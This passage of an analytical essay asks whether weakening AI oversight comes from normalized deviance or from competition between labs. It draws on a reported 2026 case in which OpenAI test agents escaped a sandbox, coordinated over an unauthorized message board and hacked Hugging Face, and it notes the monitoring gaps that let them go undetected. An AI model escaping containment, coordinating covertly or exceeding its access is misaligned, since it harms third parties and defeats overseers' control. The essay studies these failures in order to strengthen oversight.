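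Six outside reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months looking for weaknesses in the argument, including kinds of harm it did not cover. They describe several routes to harm, including one in which DeepMind's staff come to rely too much on the current model, the company's safety infrastructure weakens, and a later model exploits the weakness. The current model could also weaken the safeguards on purpose, but over-reliance requires no deception by that model, so tests of its ability to deceive cannot rule out this route.

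The reviewers cite the trading firm Knight Capital to show that ordinary oversight can let through a disastrous change. In 2012, the firm deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and cost it more than $460 million. The example supports their point that great harm does not require stealth, but it is not evidence that relying on AI causes organizational drift. The reviewers were in no position to observe such drift, because they had little contact with DeepMind and did not know which of its teams would use the model or how the company would supervise them.

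### What OpenAI's staff saw in 2026

An incident at OpenAI offers some evidence of what people in a laboratory do when they notice warning signs. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online repository for AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a test of hacking skill, which OpenAI runs with some safeguards turned off to measure what its models can do. They were meant to stay in a sandbox, but they escaped and searched for material that would help them pass.

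OpenAI published a technical report reconstructing the events and a shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on the same day in August. The table covers the events from the staff's side.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unapproved message board, and instances of forbidden internet access | OpenAI describes no intervention |
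| 27 June | An alert led responders to a hacking evaluation whose agents were exchanging messages through an internal service and using it as a route through the network | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop |
| 4–7 July | The service broke down under the agents' activity, and responders found that somebody or something had gained administrator control of it | They took it offline, repaired it and resumed the evaluations |
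| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A new alert pointed to unusual activity linked to the evaluation | They stopped the evaluation, investigated and connected OpenAI's agents with the break-in |

The agents regained internet access on 8 July, the day after the evaluations resumed, and compromised parts of Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Somebody at OpenAI had seen forbidden internet access about six weeks before the break-in, and responders had traced an alert to the hacking evaluation two weeks before the break-in. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) lists among the main findings that OpenAI did not know of its agents' role until a week after the break-in.

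The delay created a problem that NASA did not face with its seals. OpenAI was still training the model behind most of the attack while agents could reach the internet and message one another. When the company later examined one of that model's training runs, it found that the more serious forms of unauthorized communication had risen sharply, and concluded that training had reinforced the behaviour. A model in training can learn from whatever its supervisors leave in place, so tolerating an anomaly may make it more common, whereas accepting erosion on one flight does not make an O-ring more likely to erode on the next.

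Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, wrote that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". People who saw a sign and failed to act might have come to accept it, but that cannot explain the signs nobody noticed.

### Whether the anomalies had become normal

Some of the facts fit normalization of deviance. OpenAI calls the internet access that its team saw in May "disallowed", so there was a standard and a known departure from it. On 27 June, responders recognized that agents were using an improvised message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. This resembles part of the sequence that Vaughan found at NASA, in which people noticed a sign of danger, reviewed it and went ahead.

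The staff also had familiar explanations available. AI developers have long known about reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well on a task, and OpenAI describes it as a common problem whose many forms it has mostly patched. The company also deliberately trains some agents to work together, and activity that looks like hacking is expected in a hacking test. Anyone who saw the agents' messages could have explained them in one of these ways, much as NASA officials treated new foam damage as "in-family" because they had seen something like it before.

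Whether anybody normalized the violation depends on the reasoning of the people involved, which OpenAI has not published. The recorded advice fits either of two explanations. The on-call engineer could have thought that agents had been doing this since May without causing trouble, which would be normalization, because earlier calm had made a violation acceptable. Or the engineer could have believed that the sandbox would contain whatever the agents did, which would be a mistake about the sandbox and unrelated to the earlier calm.

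NASA had more than four years to get used to eroded O-rings, while at OpenAI only about a month passed between the first observation and the advice to continue. People can become complacent in a month, but only about something they have seen before, and OpenAI does not say that anyone involved in June knew what the other team had seen in May.

The response to the outage counts partly against this reading. The staff opened a security incident over the administrator-level compromise, withdrew the exposed credentials, blocked the route the agents had used and told the software's maker about the flaw. But they repaired the service without addressing the agents' readiness to misuse it, and the message board disappeared only as a side effect of the rebuild. Similarly, NASA repaired the orbiter's tiles in 1983 without addressing the foam that had damaged them.

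### Whether the information reached the people who decided

The explanation that OpenAI's own account supports most is structural secrecy, in which an organization's structure keeps safety information from decision-makers. One internal team saw the message board in May, and responders saw it on 27 June. Yet OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were unaware of the board and of the significance of the agents' communication. They treated the outage as a break-in to be repaired, and the evaluations resumed two days after responders began investigating.

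The inquiry on 17 July suggests the same thing. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to find out whether it was a victim, even though its own records contained evidence that its agents were the attackers.

OpenAI's planned reforms also suggest that its old procedures were unclear. The company promised firmer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond and who can stop a run or approve a restart. It said that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incidents and may need several kinds of specialist. A security engineer might see a compromised server, while an alignment researcher, who studies whether models do what their developers intend, might see agents that had begun to cooperate without permission. Carlucci and colleagues had described such a failure in general terms, as a signal that is delayed or lost before it reaches the person who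 can act on it.

Structural secrecy explains the restart on 7 July better than it explains the advice of 27 June. The people on call in June knew the central fact, because responders had already linked the activity to an improvised message board. They may not have known about the earlier events in May. But they knew enough to justify asking for a pause, and they did not think one was required.

OpenAI's statement about its leaders is also consistent with more than one explanation. The information may never have reached them, which would be structural secrecy, or somebody may have mentioned the message board and they failed to see why it mattered, in which case the cause would be poor judgement or unfamiliarity with the problem. The statement covers only leaders responsible for incident detection and response, so we cannot tell from it what the managers of the research knew.

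### Whether it was an ordinary security failure

Much of the incident can be explained without changing norms. The agents used previously unknown flaws in another company's software to escape a sandbox that OpenAI says it had tested. When staff closed one route, the agents found another. OpenAI calls the attack the first known case of a group of automated agents acting offensively without authorization, so its staff had no earlier disaster to help them interpret the warning signs.

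OpenAI was also not running its automated monitors on these evaluations. The monitors read the reasoning that many AI models write out as they work, and look for signs of misbehaviour. They did cover many of the company's major training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This may overstate how good the system is, because the company improved its detection of this kind of behaviour after it knew what to look for.

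OpenAI's accounts contain no evidence that oversight of the hacking evaluations had declined. The company had concentrated its monitoring on coding work and never extended it to these tests. Norm drift begins with a reduction in oversight, whereas here the controls seem to have stayed roughly the same while the models became more capable. That matches Carlucci and colleagues' prediction about the arrival of a better model more closely than their prediction about accumulating exceptions. OpenAI writes that the controls reflected its understanding of the threat at the time, but an unchanged standard can stop protecting people even when they follow it in good faith.

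A technical flaw can explain how the agents got out, but not why an evaluation kept running after responders had found its agents communicating without permission. OpenAI says that weaknesses in how it responded to early warning signs, and passed them on, contributed to the incident. Security failure therefore best explains the escape, and lost information best explains the restart in July. Normalization may explain the advice given in June, but there is too little direct evidence to favor it over an honest mistake about the sandbox.

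### What OpenAI left unexplained

The two accounts of 26 August differ on how much blame the company accepts. OpenAI writes in the technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in the shorter account that they "should have". With the second wording, OpenAI admits that staff had enough information to act and ought to have used it. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, quoted the milder wording.

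Neither account explains why the on-call staff thought the evaluation could continue, or whom they consulted. Neither describes how the team that saw the message board in May interpreted it, or whether its members told anyone. OpenAI also gives no reason for restarting the evaluations so quickly, so it is unclear whether a release date or other deadline played a part. The company says it is still reviewing the practices that shaped its response.

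On the same day, METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organizations, published a 91-page analysis of the agents' behaviour. But according to Fortune, OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period begins on the day the evaluations resumed, so it excludes the observation in May, the alert in June and the outage. The account of the decisions that matter most to the question of norm drift therefore comes from OpenAI itself.

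In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who has written a long series of posts about the incident, complains that the technical report contains essentially none of the reasoning of OpenAI's employees. He interprets the record more harshly than the company does. He writes that on several occasions a team saw agents using a message board and decided not to interfere, halt the work or tell its superiors.

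This is close to OpenAI's own description of 27 June, at least regarding the decision not to stop the run. It goes further for late May, since OpenAI says only that a team observed the activity. Mowshowitz may be right that somebody considered raising the alarm and chose not to. That would strengthen the argument for normalization, because deliberately leaving a known violation alone is closer to accepting it than losing track of it would be. Messages written at the time could settle the matter, as memoranda and testimony helped to do for *Challenger*.

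Mowshowitz also thinks OpenAI is wrong to treat the problem as mostly "prosaic", by which he means solvable with ordinary fixes. That disagreement is more about the models than the staff. A company could misjudge how dangerous its models are without having lowered its standards for supervising them, and it could have lowered those standards even if the models turned out to be harmless.

### The case that AI developers are drifting

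In September 2026, Barkett and colleagues cited the Hugging Face incident as a sign that the danger is no longer hypothetical. They argue that the way AI companies are organized makes them prone to drift towards failure, however capable their models become. A company could employ competent people and complete every safety procedure and still be drifting. The argument rests on four mechanisms drawn from three historical cases: *Challenger*, Three Mile Island (1979) and the Boeing 737 MAX (2018 and 2019).

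One warning sign is production pressure. When Airbus announced a rival aircraft, Boeing modified the existing 737 because this was faster and cheaper than designing a new one. It then gradually gave the flight-control software more power, judging each change acceptable. The software eventually pushed down the noses of two airliners in response to faulty sensor readings. Barkett and colleagues see similar pressure in the competition between AI companies and between the United States and China. They claim that people who urge caution now have to prove their case, as Thiokol's engineers did before the Challenger launch.

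They support this claim poorly. Of the four works they cite for the shift in the burden of proof, three date from 2018 or earlier, and one of those is a theoretical model of an AI race. Such works can predict pressure, but they are not evidence of what happens in a company's meetings today. The Hugging Face incident is a small piece of better evidence. Under OpenAI's new procedure, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the on-call staff apparently left the evaluation running because they saw no need to stop it, so at that time it was stopping that had to be justified. The incident does not show that competition was the reason.

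The second mechanism is false assurance from earlier success. Barkett and colleagues see it in AI developers' habit of treating good test results and uneventful deployments as proof of safety. They call it logically invalid to infer safety from an absence of disaster, which is too strong, since a clean record does rule out very high failure rates. They also claim that each generation of models deployed without incident lowers the standard for the next, but the only work they cite for this is a 2021 report on the opportunities and risks of large AI models, published before most of the deployments in question.

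Structural secrecy, the third mechanism, was prominent at Three Mile Island. Operators could not treat every routine anomaly as a crisis, so they dealt with them informally and did not systematically report them. People at the plant knew about the reactor's problems, but that knowledge never reached those with the authority to act. Barkett and colleagues argue that safety teams, product teams and leaders at AI companies are separated in a similar way. Their evidence includes safety researchers who resigned in public and said that their employers put products first. But the resignations could be explained at least as well by leaders hearing warnings and overruling them, in which case the dispute was about priorities or power. The restart at OpenAI on 7 July is a better example of structural secrecy.

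The fourth mechanism is the erosion of independent oversight. At Boeing, company employees carried out much of the safety certification that the Federal Aviation Administration was supposed to oversee, and managers at the agency overruled their own engineers. AI companies likewise define their own safety policies, carry out the evaluations and enforce the results. Barkett and colleagues add that outsiders fall further behind each year, because people gain the expertise to judge the most advanced models mainly by building them. Outsiders do depend on the companies, as OpenAI's choice of dates for METR and Redwood illustrates. But "erosion" suggests that oversight used to be stronger, and AI has never had a regulator comparable to the one that lost some of its independence in aviation. Barkett and colleagues themselves describe the governance of AI as embryonic.

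Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that while their evidence is consistent with normalization, resignations and revised safety policies would also be consistent with companies learning under difficult conditions. They propose distinguishing between the two by comparing the timing of policy changes with that of safety findings and competitors' moves.

They also admit that the comparison with older technologies is imperfect. Engineers could measure how much of an O-ring had burned away, but people who work with AI often cannot tell whether odd behaviour is an anomaly. They think this increases the danger, because people cannot correct a problem they cannot recognise. It also makes their thesis harder to apply, because people can accept something dangerous without departing from any standard if nobody has settled what normal behaviour is.

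Barkett and colleagues also concede that people in AI are much more aware of such risks than NASA or Boeing were. Several leading companies employ large safety teams and publish warnings about their own technology. Barkett and colleagues still argue that awareness will not stop normalization unless the organization changes, though they grant that this is easier to assert than to verify. OpenAI's experience gives some support to this argument. The company had studied reward hacking for a decade and built monitors to catch it, but the warning signs in May and June still did not lead it to halt the evaluation.

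OpenAI seems to have acted more readily on what it knew once there was a victim. In June, when staff knew about the unauthorized communication but not about any damage, they let the work continue. On 20 July, within a day of the new alert, OpenAI told Hugging Face what it had found, and it disclosed its role publicly the next day. By 25 July it had shut down the model responsible, and it later paused some training of other models.

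## Norm drift or competition: telling the two apart

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped some of its training and strengthened the barriers around its agents, so AI companies can tighten their controls as well as loosen them. How far oversight recovers depends partly on why it was weak. Competition and norm drift may explain different parts of a decline, because whatever starts a decline may not be what keeps it from reversing. For example, a company might shorten its reviews because a rival has released a new product. If the reviews stay short after the rival goes bankrupt, something else is now keeping them short.

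### A small model

The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let *n* be the level of review that a team accepts as right, measured as the number of actions out of every 100 that somebody ought to check. Let *c* be the pressure to do less, in the same units. The number of actions the team really checks, *h*, is then:

*h* = *n* − *c*

The team falls short of its own standard, *n*, by the amount of the pressure, *c*. In each period, the standard also moves a fraction λ of the way towards what the team actually does, so *n* falls by λ*c*. When λ is 0, people keep their standard however long they fail to meet it. When λ is 1, this period's practice becomes the next period's standard.

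Suppose *n* starts at 100, *c* is 10 and λ is 0.5. The team first checks 90 actions. After one period it accepts 95 as right and checks 85, because the pressure again holds it 10 below its standard. After six periods *n* is 70 and *h* is 60. If the pressure then ends, the team goes back to checking 70 actions, not 100. If λ were 0, the team would check 90 throughout and return to 100 as soon as the pressure ended.

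Growing pressure alone can produce exactly the same decline. In the table, the drifting team lowers its standard under constant pressure, while the pressed team keeps its standard but faces more pressure each period.

| Period | Actions checked | Drifting team | Pressed team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 in both teams | Standard 100, pressure 10 | Standard 100, pressure 10 |
| 3 | 75 in both teams | Standard 85, pressure 10 | Standard 100, pressure 25 |
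| 6 | 60 in both teams | Standard 70, pressure 10 | Standard 100, pressure 40 |
| Pressure ends | 70 and 100 | Standard 70, pressure 0 | Standard 100, pressure 0 |

A log of approvals would contain only the number of actions checked, so no amount of usage data could distinguish the teams up to the sixth period. An interviewer could distinguish them by asking how many actions the team ought to check, and an observer could by waiting for the pressure to end.

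The pressure can also come from tiredness, a deadline, or the convenience of not being interrupted. Suppose 6 of the drifting team's 10 points of pressure come from a rival and 4 from the tedium of reading prompts. If the rival disappears after the sixth period, the team goes from checking 60 actions to 66. But the tedium remains, so the standard keeps falling by 2 each period, and three periods later the team is checking 60 again. A team with λ at 0 would have gone up to 96 and stayed there.

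The model is crude. Nothing in it raises the standard, although in reality accidents do, and if the pressure never ended, the drifting team would check nothing after another twelve periods. The model also leaves out obstacles that keep practice low without changing what people think is right, such as lost skills or a promise to customers. A team that returns only to 70 may still think 100 is right but be unable to reach it, so anyone who uses the return as a test also has to ask the team which level it thinks is right.

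### Different predictions

The table takes each explanation on its own, without the other.

| Observation | If norms have drifted | If competition is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Settings without rivals | Oversight declines there too, if checking is a burden | Oversight holds up, or declines much less |
| Timing of reductions | After quiet stretches, often in small steps | After rivals' launches, or when a lead shrinks |
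| What decision-makers say they are giving up | Little or nothing, because the present level seems safe | A safer option that they would take if rivals did the same |
| Newcomers and veterans | Newcomers see the present level as normal, and veterans see the old rule as excessive | Both groups think that the present level is too low |
| What happens when the pressure lifts | Oversight recovers partly or not at all | Oversight returns to its original level |

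Some of these observations are more useful than others. A decline where there are no rivals shows that a decline can happen without competition, but competition may still matter elsewhere. Statements are easy to collect but hard to trust, because "our rivals made us do it" is a convenient excuse, and those who ask for a rule that binds everybody give up nothing until the rule exists. Lifting competitive pressure gives the most direct evidence about why a decline persists, but this seldom happens on its own.

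Competition could also start a decline that norm drift then keeps in place. Reductions in oversight would follow rivals' moves, as expected from competition, but the only partial recovery after the rivalry ended would point to norm drift. An investigator who looked only at the timing or only at the recovery would miss one of the two causes.

### Companies that name their rivals

Some of the clearest evidence for competition comes from Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs how the company manages the risks of more capable models. Anthropic had earlier pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that, under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

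Anthropic made the pause depend on its position in the race, which suggests that it still saw a pause as the safer course but was unwilling to fall behind by taking it. If it had come to think a pause was unnecessary, it would have had no reason to mention competitors, and could have dropped the pledge and argued that the danger was smaller than it had feared. In the model's terms, the company wrote *c* into its rule. If Anthropic follows the rule as written, pausing becomes an option again once it is far enough ahead.

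A conditional rule can still become a new baseline. Someone who joined Anthropic in March 2026 has only worked there under the revised policy, and may see an unconditional pledge as naive. Anyone who proposes a further change will compare it with the February version. The revision is evidence that competition caused this change, but the text doesn't show whether the company would want the old pledge back if its rivals made the same one.

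Critics of Anthropic treat the revision as part of a pattern. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz reproduces a list by Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy. It includes the revision, deals for $500 billion of computing power, and the company's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied with a list of sacrifices the company had made, such as delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that the sacrifices were substantial, though he thinks other considerations had forced several of the decisions.

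The remark about second place could mean that Anthropic would be more careful under less competitive pressure, as the competition explanation predicts, or that being in front is itself a safety measure, in which case the company gives up nothing by racing. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, defends a view close to the second. He argues that a leading company can pull others towards responsible practices, because recruits and customers reward those practices and rivals then copy them. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's strategy induces other companies to race towards superintelligence as well.

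Vaughan found that people at NASA had come to see meeting the launch schedule as part of good engineering. If employees of an AI company come to see keeping up with competitors as part of safety in the same way, they'll stop experiencing competition as pressure. They would tell an interviewer that they were giving up nothing, and the interviewer would record norm drift, even though competition had produced that belief.

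Former employees have described both norm drift and competition. When Jan Leike resigned as OpenAI's head of alignment in May 2024, he complained that "shiny products" had taken priority over safety, which describes a choice rather than forgotten standards. Barkett and colleagues list him with Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, two other former OpenAI employees, and report that several people who left described standards eroding as uneventful deployments accumulated. People who resign in protest are good witnesses to the old standard, since they evidently still held it, but they are less reliable on what their colleagues believed. Someone who thinks a practice is obviously dangerous may assume that colleagues think so too and are staying quiet for the money.

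Outsiders mostly favour the competitive explanation. In NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong*, the computer scientist Justin Cappos argues of the Hugging Face incident that competitive pressure gives companies little incentive to impose safety controls on their own. His account of the incentives is plausible, but he was not reporting what anyone at OpenAI had thought.

### Amodei's call for a slower race

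In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei (2026) warns that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom" and says that the whole industry must improve its models' capabilities more slowly. Anthropic would act alone on one point, giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to coordinate limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way. He says this coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

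This is close to what we would expect from competition. Amodei described a pace he thought safer and explained why he wanted others to adopt it at the same time. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly agreed. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Altman said the need to pace the frontier had been a primary topic at OpenAI in recent weeks. If the leaders of both companies had come to see the current pace as normal, they would have had little reason to say this.

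A call for restraint can also serve the company that makes it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei wrote his essay. The leading company benefits from any agreement that preserves the current order, whether or not its fears are sincere. This objection weakens the essay as evidence of what Amodei believes about risk, but strengthens the case that rivalry shaped his proposal.

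Anthropic did not slow down in the meantime. METR, the research organization that had examined the Hugging Face agents, reviewed Anthropic's internal data that autumn. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR found the company was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. A company that sincerely wanted to slow down but feared doing so alone would have kept going until its rivals agreed, as would one whose calls for a slowdown were insincere.

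The essay is also more about the pace of development than the everyday supervision of agents. Anthropic had made auto mode the default in Claude Code a month earlier. Leaders can worry about the race while their customers and engineers get used to approving fewer actions, so the leaders' statements are poor evidence of those groups' norms.

### Declines without a rival

NASA is the best-documented case of norms declining without commercial competition, so competition is not a necessary cause. Other kinds of pressure may still be necessary, because NASA's budgets and schedules were tight throughout.

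The stronger sign that NASA's standard had moved is its response to the heavy foam damage of 1997. Engineers reduced the damage to its customary level and went no further. In the model's terms, they could have returned to 100 but went back only to 70. A lack of money could explain this, but NASA described the customary level as acceptable, not as the best it could afford.

Individual users of coding agents are less exposed to competition. Experienced users of Claude Code turned on full auto-approve about twice as often as new ones, and the testers in Anthropic's experiment refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session. No competitor was pressing the testers to click "yes", though some professionals fear falling behind colleagues who use AI more.

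It is less clear whether the testers' norms changed. Fatigue is a form of pressure, so a tester whose standard had not moved might still approve a dangerous command after 50 prompts. Researchers could test whether fatigue explains the decline by inviting the same people back the next morning. If they again blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in the session, fatigue would be enough to explain it. If they started near 5 percent, the first session would have had a lasting effect, through habit or a changed idea of what needs checking.

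### What the training pauses restored

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training while still competing with each other. These pauses are a partial test of whether oversight can recover while competitive pressure continues.

| Pause | Length | Reason the company gave | What the company changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Two weeks for some training, longer for its largest planned run | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face | Moved resources to safety and tightened controls |
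| OpenAI, September | 11 days | A research model had reached the internet | Barred internet access, patched software, improved monitoring and shutdown systems |
| Anthropic, from November | At least six weeks | A wish to improve security and alignment, with no incident as the trigger | Moved staff to safety work and isolated its most sensitive training |

OpenAI was under pressure to stop well before it announced the first pause. In July, experts told Fortune that OpenAI's models might have crossed a threshold at which the company's own policy required it to pause their development (*AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines*, 2026). On 18 August, Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and shifted resources towards safety. On 26 August, Axios' *OpenAI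 saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company was still delaying the release of its Astra model while it re-evaluated its safety practices. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) dates the restart of its largest planned training run to 28 August.

Just over three weeks after the restart, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused its most advanced training for the second time in three months. Before resuming, it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. OpenAI said in a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* that the agents had escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. It repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training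 environment* describes the new arrangement, which includes offline environments for training and evaluation.

Neither pause happened because competition had eased. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI stopped training. If OpenAI's standard had been fixed and only competition had kept its practice below that standard, the controls should not have improved while the competition continued. The simplest explanation is that the incidents raised the standard.

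But an incident changes incentives as well as beliefs. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A company that had always known its controls were weak would also repair them once the weakness threatened its reputation or exposed it to lawsuits. The pauses suggest that companies sometimes tighten their controls while racing, but they don't show whether OpenAI had previously misjudged the danger or knowingly tolerated it.

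Anthropic's delay is more informative because no incident at the company forced it. Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns from a large body of data. Amodei said that neither a security incident nor a credible fear of one had caused the delay, and that he would extend it if necessary (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

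Incidents elsewhere had still influenced him. In September he had said he wanted a slower pace because of the Hugging Face attack and because AI was speeding up its own development. He had also urged every leading company to act as if the attack had happened to them. In the study by Madsen and colleagues, airlines similarly became safer after other airlines' accidents. On this reading, Anthropic raised its standard in response to evidence, without waiting for a disaster of its own or for its rivals to stop.

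Another reading is that Anthropic could wait because it was ahead of its competitors. Its February policy made a pause depend on its lead, and by Karpf's account it had one by September. A company with a three-month lead can delay for six weeks and still be ahead. To tell the two readings apart, we would need to see a company in second place delay its training without an incident, or a leader refuse to delay after receiving the same evidence.

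Relations between rivals had also eased slightly. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported Amodei's September proposal, and that OpenAI promised to admit independent evaluators too. But he adds that President Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold China back. Even with its rivals' support for the general idea, Anthropic had no assurance that anyone else would delay a training run.

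Outsiders cannot easily verify the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical post by a programmer who uses coding agents every day, notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. The post accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic had disclosed one of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic also warned investors in the prospectus that safety measures could slow its gains relative to competitors. New versions of two Anthropic models still came out on 9 November, and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued during the delay and would make up for some of it.

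The pauses are weaker evidence of a return to an earlier standard. Nothing OpenAI has published suggests that it once supervised these tests more closely and then relaxed. It strengthened barriers it had wrongly believed were adequate, which raised its standard rather than restoring an earlier one. Anthropic changed its practice for a time, but Amodei described its measures as voluntary steps that the company hopes to formalize later. They were not a renewed promise to pause regardless of its lead.

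It is also too early to know how long the tighter controls will last. NASA began to cut back within three years of resuming flights after *Challenger*. A comparable sign of norm drift at OpenAI would be reconnecting its training environments to the internet because nothing had escaped for a year. Competition would be the better explanation if OpenAI reconnected them because a rival's connected models were learning faster.

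### Why timing cannot settle the question

Barkett and colleagues propose to test their thesis on successive versions of companies' safety policies. If companies are learning, the changes should follow new safety information, and the thresholds for dangerous capabilities should become stricter or more precise. If deviance is becoming normal, the changes should follow competitive events, the wording should become more permissive, and provisions that let a company adjust to its competitors should become more entrenched.

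This test might separate learning from the other explanations, but it cannot separate norm drift from competition, because a company that knowingly lowers its safeguards to keep up with competitors will also change its policy after competitive events. Barkett and colleagues overlook this problem because they count production pressure as one of the mechanisms of normalization. Yet they also contrast normalization with the amoral calculator, who breaks a norm knowingly, and a company made up of such people would easily meet their test for normalization.

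Anthropic's February revision shows a flaw in the test. The test would count the revision as normalization because it made the policy more permissive and added a condition about competitors, but that condition is the best reason to think that Anthropic knew what it was giving up.

The test also leaves out the timing that norm drift predicts. If people accept less oversight because nothing has gone wrong, reductions should follow long uneventful periods. Such periods contain no alarming safety findings and may contain no moves by competitors. Barkett and colleagues' own theory implies this prediction, since false assurance from earlier success is one of their four mechanisms.

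Competitive events are so frequent that a policy change will nearly always come soon after one. Suppose that the leading companies together make one major announcement every two weeks on average, at random times. The chance that at least one falls within the 30 days before any given date is 1 − *e*^(−30/14), or about 88 percent. A researcher who found that nine out of ten revisions had followed a rival's announcement within a month would therefore have found little more than chance would produce. The timing is evidence of competition only if revisions follow such events more often than randomly chosen dates do.

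Barkett and colleagues also suggest studying whether safety commitments erode differently in states and in companies. This would help with a weakness they admit, which is that they treat erosion in both as the same phenomenon. But it would not isolate the effect of competition, because states that develop AI also have rivals. Isolating that effect would require at least one group without rivals.

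### Studies that could separate them

Because Anthropic changed the default in August 2026, people who first used Claude Code in July began with a program that asked for approval, while those who first used it in September mostly began in auto mode. Researchers could give both groups the same risky task, such as changing a live customer database, offer them the same permission settings, and ask how much review the task deserves. Norm drift predicts that the September group would consider less review normal. Competition predicts no difference, provided the groups work in similar jobs and face similar pressure from rivals.

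Such a study would need only about 350 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference if 30 percent of the July group and 40 percent of the September group would let the agent work unsupervised. Comparing people who joined just before and just after the change would reduce the risk that the groups differed in other ways. Studying later cohorts could show whether the accepted level keeps falling while the default stays the same. A single change of default could not explain that continued fall.

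An experiment could vary rivalry and past record independently. Participants would supervise a simulated agent and decide how many of its actions to check, with a penalty for each harmful action they missed. Half would compete for a prize against a faster team, and half would have no opponent. Within each half, some would start with a long uneventful period, while others would first see the agent make several mistakes. The researchers would tell everyone the agent's true error rate, so that the record gave no new information about the risk.

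Participants would then carry on without an opponent, and the researchers would compare how much each group checked:

- If competition alone lowers oversight, those who had an opponent will check less during the contest and return to the level of the others afterwards.
- If a quiet record lowers the standard by itself, those who had one will check less throughout, with or without an opponent.
- If pressure starts the decline and a quiet record keeps it in place, participants who had both an opponent and a quiet record will recover least.

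The researchers should also ask participants, before and after the contest, how many actions a careful supervisor ought to check. Their answers measure *n* directly, while their behaviour measures *h*. An afternoon in a laboratory cannot reproduce years of work in a company, so a negative result would not rule out slow drift. But a positive result would show that a quiet record can lower people's standards even when they know it proves nothing, which none of the accident reports can establish.

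A law could provide a larger test. Amodei wants Congress to make leading companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. If every American company had to wait, each would lose less ground to the others by spending time on safety. Companies that had lowered their safeguards only because of rivals should restore more of them than the law requires, and Anthropic could bring back its unconditional promise to pause. Companies whose norms had drifted would do only what the law required. The law would not cover Chinese developers, so it would relieve only some of the competitive pressure. Before it took effect, researchers would have to record which safeguards each company considers adequate, because afterwards any company could claim it had always wanted stricter rules.

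## Measures meant to keep the standard fixed

People cannot return to a standard that nobody recorded, and they may not want to return to one they no longer believe in. Accident investigators and AI researchers have proposed measures against both problems. Each measure addresses a different step in the process by which people check less, get used to it, and start the next reduction from that lower level.

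| Measure | Step it is meant to stop | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Written original standard, kept beside current practice | The present level becomes the reference | People still compare each proposal with last month |
| Waivers that expire without new evidence | A temporary exception becomes permanent | Renewal becomes routine |
| Burden of proof on those who want less oversight | People accept a reduction because nothing has happened | An uneventful record passes for proof |
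| Near-miss reporting | Lucky escapes pass for successes | Nobody acts on the reports |
| Authority independent of the schedule | Deadlines decide how much risk is acceptable | A superior overrules it |
| Reviewers from outside | A whole group shares the same lowered standard | The company controls what they see and publish |

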